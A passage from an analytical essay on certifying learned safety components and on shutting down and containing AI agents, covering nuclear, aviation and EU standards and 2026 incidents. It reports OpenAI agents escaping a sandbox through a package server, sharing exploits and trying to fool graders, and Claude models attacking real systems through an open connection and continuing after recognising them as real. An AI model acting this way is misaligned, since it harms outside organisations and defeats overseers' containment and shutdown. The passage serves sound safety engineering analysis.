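International work has not filled the gap. The IAEA's 2025 report on deploying AI grew out of a project that began in 2023. A presentation from that year, hosted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists guidance for different levels of autonomy and safety significance among the project's aims. Håkansson and Blackett (2025) reviewed the research literature for Sweden's nuclear regulator in *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*. They recommended that the industry keep adopting AI and work towards common safety requirements, and they called the difficulty of explaining a network's outputs a major obstacle. The regulator,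 which does not necessarily share their views, planned to follow developments but saw no need for specific action in the short term.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has come closest to a formal limit on credit. It divides AI into three levels: assistance to people, teamwork between people and AI, and advanced automation. In a March 2024 concept paper on the first two levels, EASA said it expected to restrict applications in which the learned part includes software or hardware at development level A or B, the two most rigorous. It attributed the restriction to the current state of knowledge and said it would revisit the restriction with experience.

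In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness and opened them for comment until February 2026. The proposal concentrates on AI that assists people or works with them. A network that flies an aircraft without a person ready to intervene would belong to EASA's third level of AI.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. The FAA plans to gain experience with lower-risk uses before moving to higher-risk ones. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and sets no redundancy requirement for learned components.

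Both agencies expect to draw on ARP6983/ED-324, an industry standard that SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are writing together. It describes a development process for aircraft and air traffic products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. Once final, it could cover training data and trained models as existing guidelines cover conventional aircraft software, but following its process would not by itself show that two learned channels fail independently.

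### Functional safety and cars

IEC 61508 offers little guidance on AI. Its 2010 edition lists using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, though a developer can still do so with a detailed justification. This rating applies only to that one use of AI.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, takes a more graded approach. It sorts AI into three classes by how well engineers can analyse it. It also separates AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that can affect the function only indirectly and from AI that cannot affect it.

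| Class in TR 5469 | Meaning | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Developers can apply existing functional safety standards | A tiny network that engineers can convert into a few readable rules |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that would provide the needed evidence | A trip network with a few inputs, a clear specification and a proof |
| III | No adequate set of methods is known | A network that must recognise every pedestrian in a camera image |

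The examples are not from TR 5469, and a certifier might disagree with them. But the classes reflect the last section's point that a network's size matters less than whether engineers can specify its task. TR 5469 also discusses architectures in which a conventional component supervises the AI or takes over from it. It is a technical report, so it has no binding requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, which would turn this material into requirements with supporting guidance and examples.

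For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI, check that the training and test data cover the conditions of use, and argue that the remaining errors pose an acceptable risk. They can use redundancy and monitoring to support that argument. The specification does not exclude learned components from any ASIL or require a conventional backup for every learned function. Requiring a backup for pedestrian recognition would be hard, since no conventional method recognises pedestrians well enough.

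### European law

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". High-risk uses include AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water.

The Act's provision on technical redundancy is much weaker than a single-failure requirement. It does not set the number of faults that a system must survive or require the backup to be independent, and the word "may" leaves developers free to use other methods. Two identical networks could arguably count as technical redundancy, even though they share every training error. Technical standards written to support the Act could make the provision stricter.

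The EU has also postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists, such as energy supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that need a safety assessment under other EU laws. For aircraft and cars, lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they revise the rules for those industries.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals with learned safety functions more directly. It permits safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but the manufacturer must involve an independent assessment body in certifying them. It also requires machines with such behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a network whose weights are fixed before sale, and manufacturers of such networks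 have an incentive to argue that it does not.

### Three positions on credit

These documents support three different answers to whether a learned component can perform a safety function.

| Position | Closest examples | What it would mean for the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from the highest safety classes | EASA's 2024 concept paper | If overheating could kill many people, the network could not provide the trip |
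| Use with an independent, non-learned fallback | The joint nuclear paper and ASTM F3269 | The network could run the heater or add an extra trip, while the comparison with 180 °C remained the credited protection |
| Graded credit with evidence | TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 | The network could be the credited trip, up to the reliability that proofs and tests support |

The best reason for excluding learned components is that the highest classes demand failure rates that nobody can measure. A regulator who cannot check a claim of 1 failure in a billion hours would have to rely on the developer's judgement, and exclusion avoids a long argument about that judgement. The weakness of exclusion is that it depends on the technique rather than the design. The two-unit toy network in the last section behaves predictably at every temperature, and an engineer can verify it by hand. Under a strict exclusion,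 a regulator would have to reject that network but could accept a conventional program of 100,000 lines.

With a non-learned fallback, the safety argument does not depend on how the network was trained or on any later update. Such a fallback suits a plant that can stop safely much better than a car in traffic.

Graded credit fits the evidence best in principle, since a network with six inputs and a complete proof deserves more trust than one that interprets video. However, it is difficult to judge whether the evidence will hold in the plant. In *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to recognise cyberattacks and other abnormal events on a small research reactor at Purdue University. They evaluated the classifiers with the F1 score, which falls with both missed events and false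 alarms.

| Classifier | F1 score on the original test data | F1 score on newly collected events |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, which separates normal from abnormal states | 99.7%, with 6 missed events | 86%, with 361 missed events |
| Level 3, one of two that sort abnormal events further | 100% | 34%, with 5,981 false alarms |

The new data included falsified signals and network attacks absent from the original data. A regulator who had granted credit based on the original scores would have greatly overestimated both classifiers. The experiment used small random forests, which are sets of decision rules, not neural networks, and it had no proof of the kind described in the last section, but it ran on a real reactor. The researchers considered such systems many years away from deployment.

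Supporters of AI in the industry object that caution also means giving up safety benefits. Håkansson and Blackett point out that AI could detect problems before equipment fails and help operators during disturbances. The joint paper gives the example of a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed box. Its AI might damage the box, but this risk could be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers would avoid.

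These benefits mostly do not depend on credit. Even under a strict exclusion, a plant could install a tool that warns of failing pumps, as long as the safety argument does not rely on it. The objection is stronger for a learned trip that detects an emergency the conventional trip would miss. The plant could still install it as an uncredited addition, but the owner would pay for the network, its sensors and its maintenance without being allowed to remove anything else, so some owners would choose not to install it.

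An additional trip also has to avoid stopping the plant too often. Suppose a reactor's conventional trip would miss one serious accident every 10,000 years that a learned trip would catch, and each needless shutdown has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to an equally serious accident. If the learned trip causes two needless shutdowns a year, it adds one accident every 50,000 years and is well worth having. At ten a year, it causes as many accidents as it prevents. A regulator could therefore let owners add learned trips without crediting them, and require them to report every needless shutdown. Those reports would also provide some of the operating evidence needed for graded credit.

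## Shutdown and containment of AI agents on computer networks

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to run commands, read files and contact other computers. It has no heater or control surfaces, but its operators still need to be able to stop it and limit what it can reach. In 2026 several agents got out of the environments where their developers were testing or training them, and these incidents provide some evidence of how such protections fail.

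### Defining and testing the two functions

An agent's shutdown function must stop every running copy within a stated time, and keep it stopped, without the model's cooperation. This includes copies started by other agents and newer versions trained from the same model. To test this, engineers could run a few hundred copies, mix in some programs that ignore requests to exit, give the order to stop, and measure how long the last one takes to stop. They should hide a few copies from whoever gives the order, because a command that works from a list will miss any copy that isn't on it.

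Containment is meant to keep all of an agent's actions inside the systems its operators have authorised it to use. Engineers can test this by setting up a server outside the boundary and trying to reach it from every place the agent's code can run. Any successful connection is a containment failure, even if it does no harm.

Shutdown and containment rely on five main parts. Isolation, usually a sandbox or virtual machine, separates the agent's code from the computer it runs on. A network filter blocks connections to other computers unless they are on an approved list. Credentials, meaning passwords and keys, determine which systems accept the agent's requests. A monitor tracks what the agent does and raises alerts, and an operator decides whether to stop the agent. The monitor and operator serve the same function as the sensors and voting circuit in the example plant's trip.

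Suppose a company tests 200 copies of an agent on one computer cluster, with each copy in its own sandbox. The copies share a password for an internal server that fetches software packages from the internet. One network filter blocks every other route out.

| What fails | Are the agents still contained? | Can the company still stop every copy in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Network filter: one rule leaves a route to the internet open | **No** | Yes, unless a copy starts running elsewhere |
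| Credentials: the shared password also opens a customer database on the same network | **No** | Yes |
| Isolation: an agent takes control of the machine under its sandbox | Yes, if the filter runs on separate equipment | **In doubt**, since the agent could start copies that nobody has listed |
| Package server: an agent takes control of it | **No** | **In doubt**, for the same reason |
| Monitor: it stops working without warning | Yes | **No**, because nobody knows there is anything to stop |
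| Operator: the person on call dismisses a genuine alert | Yes | **No** |

Fail-safe design would fix the problem in the monitor row, for example by having the cluster halt the agents whenever the monitor stops sending a regular signal. Containment also depends on the package server, because it has its own route to the internet. That row is the easiest to overlook, since engineers would probably think of the server as a convenience and not a barrier.

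### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

That row resembles an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models could attack software, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to their test tasks, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

The agents had no direct internet connection, and the network filter blocked an agent that tried to make one. But they could reach an internal package server, and agents that found flaws in its software got out through it, so the failure of one component was enough to defeat containment. The server was also a common cause of failure, because many test runs shared a password for it and agents in separate runs left each other messages there.

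The second line of defence depended on people, who had several chances to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the right test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day and later used a different flaw in the same package software, which was still a single point of failure.

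The shutdown function also performed poorly. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the decisive alert until 19 July, 11 days after the agents escaped, and stopping them took several steps.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 20 July | The type of test involved |
| By 23 July | All work with the family of research models involved, according to staff reports |
| 25 July | All training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
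| 29 July | One more version from the same family, which had seen little use |

Part of this delay arose because OpenAI widened the shutdown as it learned more. The delay in the last row is harder to excuse. Staff had reported the whole family shut down about six days earlier, so someone's list of its members was incomplete.

OpenAI had also deliberately run the models without the safeguards, instructions and automatic reviews of its public products, to measure their full abilities. In later experiments, running a model with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Switching off safeguards for a test reduces redundancy, as maintenance does in a nuclear plant, so such a test arguably needs stronger containment than ordinary use.

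### An open connection at a contractor

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a simpler failure. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. A configuration error had left the test environments, supplied by the contractor Irregular, connected to the internet when Anthropic thought they were offline. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until July, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

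Again a single fault was enough, and this time no agent had to break anything to get out. Anthropic lists several checks that might have prevented the incidents, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time. Nuclear analysts assume that undetectable failures are already present. An analyst who made that assumption here would have treated the connection as already open and asked what other safeguards contained the agents.

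The only remaining safeguard was the model's own judgement, which the same misunderstanding weakened. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, so in their written reasoning they mostly treated real companies as part of the exercise. In all four runs with the oldest model, Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually identified the target as real in its reasoning but continued attacking. Only one of the six runs ended because the model recognised a real target and stopped. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that this was its newest model, but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled incidents. One run is not enough evidence for a safety argument to rely on a model's restraint.

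Anthropic's figures also don't show how often its models misuse an open connection, because the company has not reported how many of the 141,006 runs used the faulty configuration. Six runs is about 1 in 23,500 of the total, but if only 60 runs used that configuration, the rate would be 1 in 10.

Incidents involving Meta and Google also occurred in tests that Irregular ran. If one configuration error caused all of these incidents, the companies shared a common cause of failure. If the errors were separate, the shared weakness was probably in how the contractor checked its environments. Anthropic's post covers only its own models, so it isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

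### The training run of 20 September

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* attributes this to another configuration error, so a single fault had again defeated the containment barriers. This time the next layer, a monitor, worked and flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the agent had queried a public chatbot and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It is unclear from these reports how long the affected run continued after the review began, or whether other runs had the same faulty setting.

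The agent had already contacted an outside system, so containment had failed before anyone saw the alert. A monitor can limit the damage only if detection, decision and shutdown together take less time than the damage does, just as the example plant's trip has to act before the vessel reaches 200 °C. When OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident through its new monitoring system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to shut them down. But OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how it would perform in an unfamiliar one.

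### When an agent can act on its own barriers

An agent can look for a flaw in a barrier, use the first barrier it defeats to attack the next, and pass on what it finds. By contrast, a heater does not tamper with its trip. The example plant's valves jam because of dirt or wear, and one jammed valve does not affect the other.

By 19 July, agents had enough access to OpenAI's cloud systems to create new network connections, which could have exposed some internal equipment to the internet. The same month, agents running on a second model regained administrator control of the package server with material that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and models sometimes tried to alter the record of their own work to fool the automatic graders. OpenAI found no attempt that changed the logs its graders and monitors relied on.

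A rough calculation shows how much sharing matters. Suppose two barriers stand between 1,000 agents and the internet, and any one attempt on a barrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If each agent works alone and tries each barrier once, the chance that any of them gets through both is about

1,000 × (1/1,000)² = 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that an agent that gets past the first barrier tells the others how. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 attempts on the first barrier succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. All 1,000 agents can then try the second barrier, with the same chance of success. The chance that they defeat both is

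0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 40%,

which is about 400 times higher, even though the barriers are no weaker and no agent has tried either of them more than once.

Attempts to get past the barriers also cluster around certain tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the July test, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents that had more time to work were also more likely to join in. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly concludes from limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks that persistence gives such models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A barrier's failure rate thus depends partly on the task behind it, and a rate measured on easy tasks may be far too low for impossible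 ones.

The single-failure criterion can accommodate AI agents because it counts a failure together with all its consequences. For an agent, those consequences have to include anything it could do next, much as a worst-case analysis of a learned controller assumes that it could issue any command. If an agent takes over the machine under its sandbox, the analyst should treat every password on that machine as stolen and every filter the machine can reconfigure as open. Only barriers that the agent cannot reach from that machine still count. Even if the agent cannot reach it, a monitor built on a similar model is a doubtful barrier because it may share the agent's errors.

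Containment and shutdown also depend on each other more than they do in a plant. An operator who owns the cluster can cut its power, and no software can override that. But if an agent has copied its model to someone else's computers, cutting the power no longer stops every copy. Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself to outside computers.

### What security engineers already assume

Arguably, none of this is new. Security engineering has always assumed an intelligent opponent who looks for the weakest point. Its standard remedies are to give each program as little access as possible, divide networks into separate segments and expect some defences to fail. OpenAI's incident report calls these fundamentals as vital as ever, but warns that groups of agents find gaps far faster than people do.

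The objection is right, and it corrects a weakness in the single-failure criterion. Nuclear analysts may leave out a failure that is too improbable to be credible. When the barrier contains an agent, a failure must count as credible if a capable agent could cause it, however rarely it would happen by chance. Security engineers can test for such failures by red-teaming, in which people or other models deliberately attack the barriers. Passing the test shows only that the barriers withstood those attackers. A stronger model may find a flaw that a weaker one missed, so the barriers need to be tested again for each new model.

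The criterion is useful here because an engineer who thinks mainly about attacks may overlook a connection that was simply left open, which is how Claude reached the internet. It also requires engineers to establish whether the system stays safe if each part fails, whereas "defence in depth" can mean little more than a long list of safeguards. Together, the two approaches suggest that if the agents control any one barrier, or if it was never switched on, another barrier that they cannot reach from there must still contain them, and the operators must still be able to stop every copy. OpenAI's set-up in July would have failed this test at the package server, and Irregular's at the network configuration.

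### What developers now propose

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to older safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

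OpenAI's proposal covers alignment training (teaching the model to behave as intended), containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that it applies only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model inside or outside the company. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives more detail on how staff would review each case. Several of the measures deal with a particular single failure.

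| Proposed measure | Failure it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time | The operator is absent | An operator who answers and wrongly lets the run continue, as on 27 June |
| Versions of the model in training attack the sandbox, the infrastructure and every service the model can touch | An unknown flaw in a shared service | Flaws that only a later version could find |
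| Staff store the agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them | Lost or falsified evidence | The incident itself, since records only help afterwards |
| A colleague writes a report against the safety case, and each senior reviewer can veto the run | One person's misjudgement | A misjudgement that the whole company shares |

If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, staff would have to start a plan for pausing all affected runs. This requirement would have mattered in early July, when testing resumed two days after OpenAI found agents in control of its server.

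An earlier change addresses cases where the operator responds but misjudges the situation. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes rules under which OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of discovering a concern. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default when in doubt is now to stop, as in a fail-safe circuit. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. The two steps can take an hour, which would have been fast enough in July but not on 20 September, when the agent got out before the first alert.

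OpenAI's later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), comes closest to a single-failure requirement. Frontier training now has no live internet access. Sandboxes, virtual machines and a perimeter around the whole cluster contain the models, and teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to escape. If one layer fails, OpenAI expects the others to help prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. An alarm raised after an escape would satisfy that commitment but not the single-failure criterion, which would require OpenAI to show that the agents stay contained when any one layer fails.

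American security agencies have also published voluntary practices, dated 16 October, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises. The agencies ask developers to have shutdown policies for when a control fails, or when a monitor goes down or shows signs of tampering. Before restarting agents, operators should check that the monitors, logs, network lists and shutdown mechanisms all work. The agencies also recommend discarding infrastructure after each run, which would have removed the leftover material that helped OpenAI's second model.

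According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI went further on 30 November and proposed industry-wide limits on how capable AI systems may become. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would test whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards. Testing only monitoring is an odd choice, because monitoring depends more on the model's behaviour than a network perimeter does. A developer could pass and still have 200 agents sharing one package server. Adding a timed shutdown and an attempt to connect from every sandbox would take little effort, and both give results that an outside inspector can check.
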